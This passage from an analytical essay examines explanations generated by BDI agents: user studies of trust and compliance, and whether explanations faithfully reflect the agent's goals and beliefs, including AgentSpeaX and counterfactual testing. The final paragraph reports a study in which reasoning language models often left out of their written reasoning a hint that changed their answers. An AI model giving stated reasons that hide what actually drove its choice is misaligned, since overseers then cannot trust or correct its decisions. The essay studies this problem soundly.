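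The increase in desirability should be interpreted more cautiously. The robot behaved the same way with or without an explanation, but people judged its behaviour more favourably once they had heard one. This is helpful if they had misunderstood harmless behaviour. But if the robot should have behaved differently, a good explanation could persuade its owner to tolerate a fault she would otherwise have reported.

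### Children who ignored the robot's advice

In Kaptein's field study of PAL, a system that helps children with type 1 diabetes, explanations appeared to have the opposite effect on behaviour from the one the researchers expected. Forty-eight Dutch and Italian children used the system for two and a half to three months, and Kaptein analysed data from 47 of them. The children rotated between explanations in plain wording, the same kind in emotional wording, and no explanation.

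When a child logged in, PAL showed four activities and suggested the top one. This is how often children followed the suggestion:

| Explanation | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Emotional wording | 11% |
| Plain wording | 7% |

The figures come from only 15 children, because PAL made these suggestions only in the second phase and not every child received them under all three conditions. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.037), but no two conditions differed significantly after Kaptein adjusted for testing three pairs. He then pooled the two kinds of explanation and found that children followed 9 per cent of explained suggestions and 23 per cent of unexplained ones (p = 0.011). These results are reasonable evidence of a difference in this small group, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of its size.

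The explanations had no significant effect on how many quiz questions children answered or how often they asked for another tip. Children could also press a question mark to ask for an explanation, but few did, and only three requested explanations in both the plain and the emotional conditions.

Kaptein offers three possible reasons why children followed explained suggestions less often. They may not have read the longer messages, and so chose more or less at random. They may have read them and decided they already knew what the activity would teach. Or the explanation may have made them stubborn.

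The first reason doesn't fit the numbers well. A child who ignored the robot and picked one of the four activities at random would choose the suggested one 25 per cent of the time. Children followed the suggestion about that often without explanations, and much less often with them. Longer messages could still explain the result if they led children to close the screen without choosing an activity, which also counted as not following the suggestion.

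If the second reason is right, the explanations may have been useful. A child who already recognises low blood sugar has a good reason to skip a quiz about it. Because PAL chose at random which of an activity's goals to mention, it could easily have mentioned one that she had already mastered. To find out whether skipping was a good decision, researchers would have to measure what she learned as well as whether she followed the robot's suggestion.

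### A full explanation, a short one or none

Winikoff's 2026 experiment tested the full and contrastive explanations that his algorithm produces. He analysed the responses of 104 of the 161 people who took part online. These 104 were divided almost equally into three groups, which read full explanations, contrastive explanations or no explanation.

He excluded 30 people for failing attention checks and another 27 for giving inconsistent answers about trust. The second exclusion is awkward because trust was one of the main things he wanted to measure. If one type of explanation made people's trust less stable, excluding those 27 people could have hidden some of that effect.

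Each participant read about three actions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. In one scenario, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and does not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation mentions only the missing mixer. At the end of the survey, all participants, including those who had read no explanations, saw both explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred.

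These are the median trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Group | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| No explanations | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full explanations | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The bottom row has two values for each system because Winikoff gives 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone in one passage and the reverse in another. Either way, people who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems significantly more than people who read full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). Neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people who read no explanation, so the experiment did not show that explaining increased trust.

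Winikoff also asked whether the system had done what it should. The results varied by scenario, as did people's preferences:

| What the system did | Explanation people preferred | Confidence that it acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than full |
| Robot mixed the ingredients by hand | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than full |
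| Robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | Full | Higher with none than full |
| Drone flew towards a charging station | Full | Higher with none than full |
| Drone handed over supplies | No significant preference | No significant difference |
| Drone flew towards the depot | Opinion split | No significant difference |

In two scenarios, full explanations left readers less confident in the system's correctness than no explanation did, yet people preferred full explanations in both. This is the clearest case in these studies of a preferred explanation having an unwelcome effect. Winikoff also writes that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but his test of trust found no significant difference. Only the drop in confidence was significant (p = 0.010 and 0.012). He adjusted these results for comparing three groups but apparently not for testing six scenarios, so they are only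 suggestive.

People rated the quality of the two types of explanation about the same, and were no more likely to find the contrastive ones the right length. Contrastive explanations improved people's sense that they understood the system in only one of the six scenarios, and that improvement could easily be due to chance.

### Why the short answers did better, but not always

Winikoff suspects that people lost confidence because the full explanations were too long or complex. They were repetitive. In the first scenario, the robot says that it has not collected the ingredients, has not collected everything it needs and wants to collect everything it needs.

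The wording in Winikoff's supplementary material suggests another possible cause of the difference in trust for the drone. In the last two scenarios, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation says that it has a task to guide a responder. Anyone who noticed the mismatch had a good reason to trust the drone less. The contrastive explanations leave this task out, so part of their advantage may come from omitting a mistake rather than from being short. This doesn't apply to the pancake robot, for which the difference in trust was more strongly significant.

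Contrastive explanations lost their appeal when the foil, the alternative to which the robot's action was compared, didn't match what people were wondering about. When the robot turned a pancake, the program compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake, so its explanation mentioned the spatula but not that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that few people had expected the robot to toss it.

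The charging scenario seems to have the same problem. The contrastive explanation was that the drone flew towards the station instead of charging because it wasn't at the station yet. That is true, but the drone had agreed to guide a responder, and most people would probably wonder why it flew off instead. The reason was its low battery, which only the full explanation included. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

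Participants managed well without explanations because they learned from the scenarios that there was no mixer and that the battery was low, so they could work out the reasons. The experiment didn't test how an explanation would affect someone who sees a drone fly away but can't see its battery level.

People who generally trusted technology more also tended to trust the robot more (a correlation of 0.52), and likewise the drone (0.38). A designer who rewords explanations to raise trust therefore faces differences between people that existed before the agent said anything.

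### When higher trust is a benefit

Winikoff treats higher trust as a good result because the systems in his scenarios were trustworthy. In real use, an agent will sometimes be wrong, so its users need appropriate trust, which matches how reliable the agent is. An explanation that increased people's trust in a faulty drone would be harmful.

Suppose a drone makes ten decisions, eight right and two wrong. Without explanations, its operator accepts six of the right decisions and one of the wrong ones. One type of explanation persuades her to accept all ten. Another leads her to accept only the eight right ones. She would probably report more trust after the first type, although it persuaded her to accept both wrong decisions.

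To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to test agents that make mistakes and count separately how often people accept right and wrong decisions. The main experiments did not do this. The BlocksWorld agent was cooperative, RescueBot asked for help instead of misidentifying victims, and Winikoff's robot and drone acted more or less sensibly. Greater reliance on RescueBot may have been appropriate, but we can't tell whether people would have relied on it less if it had started making mistakes.

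Explanations that cite beliefs could be especially useful for detecting mistakes, because an agent's beliefs may be false. If the drone reports that it is going to charge because its battery is low, but the operator's screen shows a full battery, she learns that one of the readings is wrong. Her trust should fall until she finds out which. An explanation that cites only the drone's goal of supporting the rescue would not help her notice the problem.

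A fall in confidence can therefore be the right response to an explanation. In the charging scenario, some readers may have thought that the drone shouldn't leave a responder it had agreed to guide. The full explanation doesn't mention the responder, so it could reasonably have made these readers doubt the decision more. Whether the explanation failed depends on whether the drone should have left, which people might disagree about.

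Winikoff cites a study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations made people significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss, but did not improve their understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. Explanations can help in this way even if they make people trust the vehicle less.

Working with an agent may also help people judge how much to trust it. Verhagen found initial evidence that people adjust their trust more accurately when they act jointly with the agent. In another of his studies, on morally sensitive decisions, people took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the potential consequences. An operator who feels responsible has a reason to check what the drone proposes, but researchers would have to let the drone make mistakes to find out whether she would catch them.

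## Whether the explanations are faithful to what the agent did

People can like an explanation and work better with it even if it is false. Suppose a drone's operator is told that it left because its battery was low, when it left because of a bug in its program. She will check the battery and never find the bug. The studies of preference and performance did not check the explanations against the agents' decisions, so they can't show whether users were misled in this way.

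Some builders of BDI agents think their explanations are largely faithful because the explanations come from the same goals and beliefs that the program used. This argument is strong for some parts of an explanation and weak for others.

### Why a BDI explanation should be true

Suppose the coffee agent needs coffee and its interpreter reaches the kitchen plan, whose context condition is that a staff card is available. The interpreter finds that belief in the belief base and commits the agent to the plan. If a logging program copies the belief at that moment, the explanation "I believed a staff card was available" reports the belief that made the plan usable, and nobody has to infer it from the agent's behaviour. The same applies to goals, since a plan for getting coffee runs only when that goal has come up.

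The argument works well for triggers and context conditions, which the interpreter has to check before it can use a plan. But an explanation also depends on things the interpreter doesn't check: how the designer named and arranged the goals, which preferences the explainer inferred, which factors it selected and how somebody worded them.

### Same behaviour, different reasons

Two agents can behave identically and explain themselves differently. Harbers and colleagues describe two versions of the virtual job applicant, whose developers rewrote its goals. Both versions propose a 40-hour week and accept a good offer. The first proposes 40 hours because it wants to explore both sides' wishes about working hours, while the second wants to work no more than 40 hours so that it has time to prepare for a trip. The exercise teaches people to ask about the interests behind a demand, so the second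 explanation is much more useful to a trainee.

Each explanation cites a goal that really is in the program, but the goal's name has no effect on what the agent does. If a programmer replaced "make a world trip" with "repay a loan" throughout, the applicant would make the same offers. A person who wanted to travel might also accept a lower salary in return for unpaid leave, but the applicant would do so only if somebody had written a plan for it. This hardly matters for a fictional character, but a care robot that explains its actions by a goal called "keep the user healthy" may lead people to expect it to do much more for their health than its plans cover.

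The position of an action in the hierarchy can have a similar effect. The coffee agent gets a card, walks to the kitchen and operates the machine. A programmer could make the walk the last step of getting a card or the first step of using the machine, and the agent would do the same things in the same order. But if explanations give the goal directly above the action, the explanation for the walk would change from "I wanted a staff card" to "I wanted to use the machine".

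Harbers and colleagues suggest adding background beliefs that improve explanations without changing behaviour, which raises a related problem. Suppose the coffee agent explains that it took a card because the kitchen machine needs one. If someone later switches off the card reader, the agent will keep fetching a card and giving the same reason, because nothing in its program updates the belief. It would be more accurate to present the machine's need for a card as the designer's reason for including the card-fetching step.

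### Preferences inferred from a choice

Winikoff's algorithm infers preferences at "one" nodes, but whether an agent has those preferences depends on how its interpreter selects plans. Bordini and Hübner explain in *Jason* (2007) that programmers can give the Jason platform their own selection function. If they keep the default, the agent takes the first usable plan without comparing it with the others. Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers observe in *Declarative Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents* that the reasons for preferring a plan then "remain in the programmer's mind".

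The coffee scenario shows that an inferred preference can differ from the intended one. In the 2021 version by Winikoff and colleagues, the visitor prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's, and this outweighs cost and distance. In the run that Winikoff uses in 2026, the agent has money but goes to the kitchen, and the algorithm reports that it prefers the kitchen to the shop. The papers don't contradict each other, because the later one doesn't carry over the visitor's tastes. But if a programmer wrote a Jason agent with those tastes in mind and happened to put the kitchen plan first, the agent would behave exactly as in the 2026 run, and the algorithm would report the opposite of what the programmer intended.

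A designer can avoid this by making the choice a "sone" node, but it is easy to add a preference the agent doesn't have when writing an explanation in English. To illustrate their method, Winikoff and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot explaining that it preferred taking garbage to the bin over continuing to explore. But in the robot program they use as a case study, one plan requires garbage to be present and the other requires it to be absent. The robot can never use both plans at once, so it has no preference to report, and the actual output doesn't include one.

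The care robot designed by Cranefield and colleagues chooses plans by preference, but it needs an extra program to compare them while the robot runs. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues propose a method that keeps Jason's usual way of choosing plans. The programmer states preferences between outcomes, such as having free coffee rather than paying for it, and describes what each action is expected to do. Before the agent runs, another program predicts the outcomes of its plans in different situations and puts the best plan for each situation first.

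The order of the plans then reflects preferences that somebody has written down. However, the program the agent runs no longer contains those preferences, so an explainer would need the original version. The explainer should also say that the preference is based on a prediction. The kitchen plan will still come first even if the kitchen has started charging for coffee.

### Loops and failed plans

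The cleaning robot also shows why a goal-plan tree is not enough. If the robot finds no garbage at its location, it moves to the next one and starts checking again, so the goal of checking contains itself as a subgoal. If it finds garbage at the second location, an explanation built from all the conditions on the path to picking it up would include both the belief that there was no garbage and the belief that there was garbage. Both beliefs were correct when the robot held them, but they contradict each other if the explanation leaves out the times.

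When a plan fails, the true reason for the agent's next choice depends on the platform. According to the Jason developers' FAQ, some platforms list the usable plans when the agent first makes a choice, and return to that list if the chosen plan fails. In Jason, a failure creates a new event. If the programmer has the agent respond by trying the goal again, Jason rechecks which plans are usable.

Suppose the coffee agent goes to Ann's office, finds her gone and has to choose again, but somebody has borrowed the last staff card in the meantime. In Jason, the agent would go to the shop because it now believes no card is available. With the same goal-plan tree, a platform that kept the original list might send it to the kitchen, because a card was available before it set out.

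A Jason agent may also repeat a failed plan. If Ann is at her desk but has run out of coffee pods, the office plan's context condition still holds, and the agent may choose it again. Jason's developers suggest recording failed attempts as beliefs to prevent this. An explanation could then cite the belief "I have already tried the office", and it would be faithful because that belief ruled out the office plan.

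### True but incomplete, and accurate until reworded

All the short explanations in this literature omit some causes. For example, "I had a card of my own" is a true answer to why the coffee agent took its card. But if the agent prefers Ann's coffee, it also needed Ann to be out before it would take the card. A user who hears only about the card will wrongly expect the agent to go to the kitchen tomorrow even if Ann is in.

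An explanation that omits some factors can still be faithful, since the factors it includes may all be true causes. But a user can't tell whether it includes everything that mattered or just a selection, so she needs a way to ask for the rest.

A person who puts the factors into English can also introduce errors. In Winikoff's 2026 experiment, software generated the explanations and a person reworded them. This is a reasonable way to prepare a survey, but the participants were not judging the program's own sentences.

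Negation is easy to mistranslate. A Jason programmer can write `not annInOffice`, which is true when the agent has no belief that Ann is in, or `~annInOffice`, which is true when it believes she is not. The developers' notes explain how to test whether an agent is uncertain, by checking that it holds neither belief. A person or a language model might well translate both expressions as "Ann was out", which is faithful only to the second.

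### AgentSpeaX: reasons with times

*AgentSpeaX* (2026) is the most complete attempt so far to keep explanations faithful. A separate program, written in the logic language Prolog, receives a record of the agent's actions, goals, beliefs and chosen plans. A user or another agent can ask why the agent did something at a particular time, and may name an alternative (a foil) to compare it with. If the action did not happen at that time, the program returns no factors to explain it.

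Every factor includes the time at which it contributed to the decision:

```
D:(G, t)         at time t, the agent was pursuing goal G
B:(C, t)         at time t, it believed condition C
V:(P1 < P2, t)   at time t, it preferred plan P2 to plan P1
```

Winikoff and colleagues give five rules for finding these factors:

| Factor | When the program includes it |
|---|---|
| Goal | The agent adopted a plan for this goal, and the action is in that plan or in one below it |
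| Precondition | The agent believed it when it acted, and earlier steps had not already made it true |
| Context condition | It held when the agent chose a plan that led to the action |
| Failed alternative | Another plan for the same goal was unusable because its context condition did not hold |
| Valuing | Another plan for the same goal was usable, but the agent preferred the one it chose |

The last two rules are narrower for Jason. The program cites a failed alternative only if its plan comes before the chosen plan in the file, and reports a valuing only if it has separate information about preferences.

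Applying these rules to the coffee agent gives a different explanation from Winikoff's algorithm. Suppose its plans are in the order kitchen, office, shop, and its own card comes before a colleague's. It chooses the kitchen plan at time 1 and the plan for using its own card at time 2, then takes the card at time 3. Both cards are available, the agent has money and Ann is out. The factors for taking the card are:

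```
D:(getCoffee, 1)
D:(getStaffCard, 2)
B:(staffCardAvailable, 1)
B:(ownCard, 2)
B:(ownCard, 3)
```

The agent's belief about its own card appears twice, as the context condition of the plan at time 2 and the precondition of the action at time 3. The program leaves out Ann's absence because the office plan comes after the kitchen plan, so the agent would have gone to the kitchen anyway. If the office plan came first, the program would include her absence.

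The two goals are less satisfactory. They are the choice nodes that Winikoff's algorithm leaves out as uninformative. AgentSpeaX includes them because its rule takes goals from plan triggers, and in AgentSpeak code "get kitchen coffee" is a way of achieving a goal, not a goal. The prototype's output partly avoids this problem by listing plan names as desires. These may be more informative, but they are only labels the programmer gave to methods.

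### What earlier steps had already made true

The rule for preconditions uses what Winikoff and colleagues call a residual. If C is an action's precondition and S is the set of facts that earlier steps were bound to have made true, the residual C′ is a condition such that:

S and C′ together guarantee C

Suppose the kitchen machine works only if the agent has a card, the agent is in the kitchen and the power is on. The earlier steps supplied the card and took the agent to the kitchen, so the residual condition is that the power is on, and the explanation includes only the agent's belief that this condition holds. If the earlier steps had secured all three conditions, the explanation would include no beliefs about them.

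The program finds the residual by splitting the precondition into alternatives joined by "or" and removing from each the facts that earlier steps secured. The procedure as printed makes a mistake when this leaves an alternative empty. Suppose the machine accepts either a staff card or a visitor's pass, and the agent has already fetched a card. The precondition is satisfied, so the program should cite nothing, but the procedure discards the card alternative and keeps the pass alternative. The explanation would then be that the agent believed it had a visitor's pass, even if it had never had one.

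This mistake is easy to fix by returning an empty residual as soon as any alternative is completely satisfied. It also shows that an explainer can produce a false reason even from a perfect log. The logical definition doesn't prevent the mistake, because having a pass would be enough to guarantee the precondition. The program also needs to check that the agent believed the residual.

### What AgentSpeaX assumes and what its prototype shows

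AgentSpeaX needs a log of the agent's beliefs at each point in time, the particular plans it chose and every step it took. Jason provides much of this because it can save an agent's mental state to a file after every reasoning cycle.

The method's main assumption is that each action appears in only one plan. If the coffee agent also goes to the kitchen to wash its cup, the programmer has to give the two walks different names. Otherwise the program could cite clean cups as the reason for a trip the agent made for coffee. Winikoff and colleagues say their assumptions may lead to additional factors but not incorrect ones. In this example the additional factor would be incorrect, so the claim depends on programmers naming actions carefully.

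The program ignores preconditions and effects that nobody has specified, and it follows only simple rules for deriving one belief from others. It only partly handles built-in operations such as sending messages. These omissions make an explanation less detailed, but not necessarily false.

Support for plans triggered by a new belief is also incomplete. This gap is more serious because such plans are common. In Bordini and Hübner's version of the cleaning robot, noticing garbage triggers the plan for dealing with it. To explain that fully, the program would have to link the new belief to whatever the robot did earlier to cause it. The case study instead uses a version in which the robot responds to garbage while pursuing the goal of checking locations.

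Winikoff and colleagues also say that their explanations remain faithful when plans fail, but none of the five rules mentions a failed attempt, although the 2021 algorithm had a factor for one. If a Jason agent chooses again after a failure, AgentSpeaX can explain the new choice by the agent's beliefs at the time. It can't add that the agent had tried something else first unless the programmer stored the earlier attempt as a belief.

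The question in the case study is why the robot picked up garbage at time 2. The printed answer has eight factors, including that the robot believed there was no garbage at time 1 and that there was garbage at time 2, so it handles the loop correctly. Two of the factors, that the condition "garbage is here" held and that "garbage is not here" failed, amount to the same fact.

This shows that a program can apply the rules to a run with loops and repeated actions. Winikoff and colleagues translated the Jason run into the explainer's format by hand, although they say the log contains the information needed to automate this. They have not measured how often the factors are correct across different programs, how much the logging slows an agent down, or whether people can understand the answers. They also have not tested whether the agent would have acted differently without the cited factors.

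### Changing a belief and running the choice again

Such a test is fairly simple for a BDI agent, because its beliefs are separate items that a tester can change:

1. Restore the agent's state from just before it made the choice.
2. Change one cited belief, along with any beliefs the agent derives from it.
3. Run the interpreter again, keeping any random choices the same.
4. See whether the agent still takes the action.

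If the action changes, the belief made a difference. If s is the original state and b is the belief, it passes the test when:

choice(s) ≠ choice(s with b changed)

We can apply this to the six factors that Winikoff's algorithm gives for taking the agent's own card. One agent considers the kitchen, office and shop in that order, and its own card before a colleague's, and uses the first usable plan. The other compares its options and prefers the office to the kitchen, the kitchen to the shop, and its own card to a colleague's. In the original run, Ann is out, everything else is available, and both agents take their own cards.

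| Cited factor | Change | Agent that uses the first usable plan | Agent that compares options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted kitchen coffee | Remove the kitchen plan | Goes to the shop | Goes to the shop |
| Had its own card | Remove that belief | Borrows a card | Borrows a card |
| A staff card was available | Make it unavailable | Goes to the shop | Goes to the shop |
| Ann was out | Put her in her office | Still takes its own card | Goes to her office |
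| Preferred its own card | Reverse the preference | No preference to reverse | Borrows a card |
| Preferred the kitchen to the shop | Reverse the preference | No preference to reverse | Goes to the shop |

All six factors are faithful for the agent that compares options, but only the first three are faithful for the other agent. The two agents' original runs look the same. If a designer drew both trees with "one" nodes, the algorithm would return the same explanation for both.

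The tester has to make each change at the right time. Suppose the agent that compares options has already set off for the kitchen when Ann returns. It may keep walking because it has committed to its plan, so changing its belief about Ann at that stage would have no effect, even though her earlier absence explains why it chose the kitchen. The times in AgentSpeaX's factors show which state to restore.

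### When another reason would have produced the same action

The test can miss a real cause if the agent has a backup. Suppose the user asks why the agent went to the kitchen, and the explanation includes the fact that it had its own card. If the tester removes that card, the agent borrows a colleague's and still goes to the kitchen. Its own card therefore seems not to matter, although the agent originally used it.

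The tester can reveal the effect of the agent's own card by removing the colleague's card in both runs. The agent then goes to the kitchen if it has its own card and to the shop if it doesn't. When no cards are left, she must also change the belief that a staff card is available, or the agent will start the kitchen plan and get stuck.

Testing every combination of ten true-or-false beliefs would take 1,024 runs. A computer could do this quickly for a small agent, but the results would be hard to interpret, because almost any belief might matter if enough other options were missing. Removing only the backups that the agent did not use in the original run is more sensible. A belief that matters only when those backups are removed belongs in an account of how the agent acted, but the explanation shouldn't imply that the agent would have done something else without that belief.

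A factor can also pass the test and still be misleading. The designer made the agent fetch a card only if it believes the kitchen machine needs one, but added this condition only to improve the explanation. The belief passes the test because the agent no longer fetches a card when a tester removes the belief. The tester can discover the problem by changing the machine instead of the belief. If the agent has a chance to notice that the machine no longer needs a card and still fetches one, its explanation doesn't reflect any ability to respond to that fact.

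The same approach works for goals with persuasive names. Removing the job applicant's goal of making a world trip would stop the actions below it, so the goal would pass the test. To check whether the name is justified, the tester could offer the applicant something a traveller would want, such as six months of unpaid leave, and see whether it responds.

### Testing explanations from outside the agent

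Debrief, the component that explained simulated pilots' decisions, used a version of this test by removing facts and rerunning the decision. Its explanations therefore have better support than one might expect from a separate program, although it could miss a cause if another fact would have led to the same decision. An explainer that relies on a description written by hand doesn't test its explanations this way, but a tester can. If it reports that a rifleman checked his rules of engagement, the tester can change the rules to forbid firing and rerun the simulation. If he still shoots, the check was not part of his decision.

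A tester could check PAL, the system that chose activities for children with diabetes, by removing the learning goal that the robot mentioned and seeing whether PAL still chose the same activity. An activity that served three goals might still rank first because of the other two, which would mean the goal the child heard about made no difference to the choice. ChatBDI's descriptions of a robot's plans would need a different check, because they concern what the robot may do in general. A tester could put the robot in the situations described and see whether it uses the plans as stated.

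A robot controlled by a neural network may have no separate entry for "the kitchen is closed" that a tester could change. The tester can instead close the kitchen in a simulation and check whether the robot behaves as the explanation predicts. But if the robot goes to the shop, this doesn't establish that it has a belief about the kitchen, since it may be responding to something else that changed, such as the lights being off.

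Researchers have applied a similar test to language models, which can give fluent reasons for their answers without drawing them from a record of the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. These figures cover two models from early 2025 and one kind of influence, so they are not a general rate of unfaithfulness. If a BDI agent used a hint as a context condition, its log would record the hint, and an explainer could report it every time. But if the agent used a language model to choose a plan, its log would show only the model's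 choice, and the model's stated reasons would need testing in the same way.
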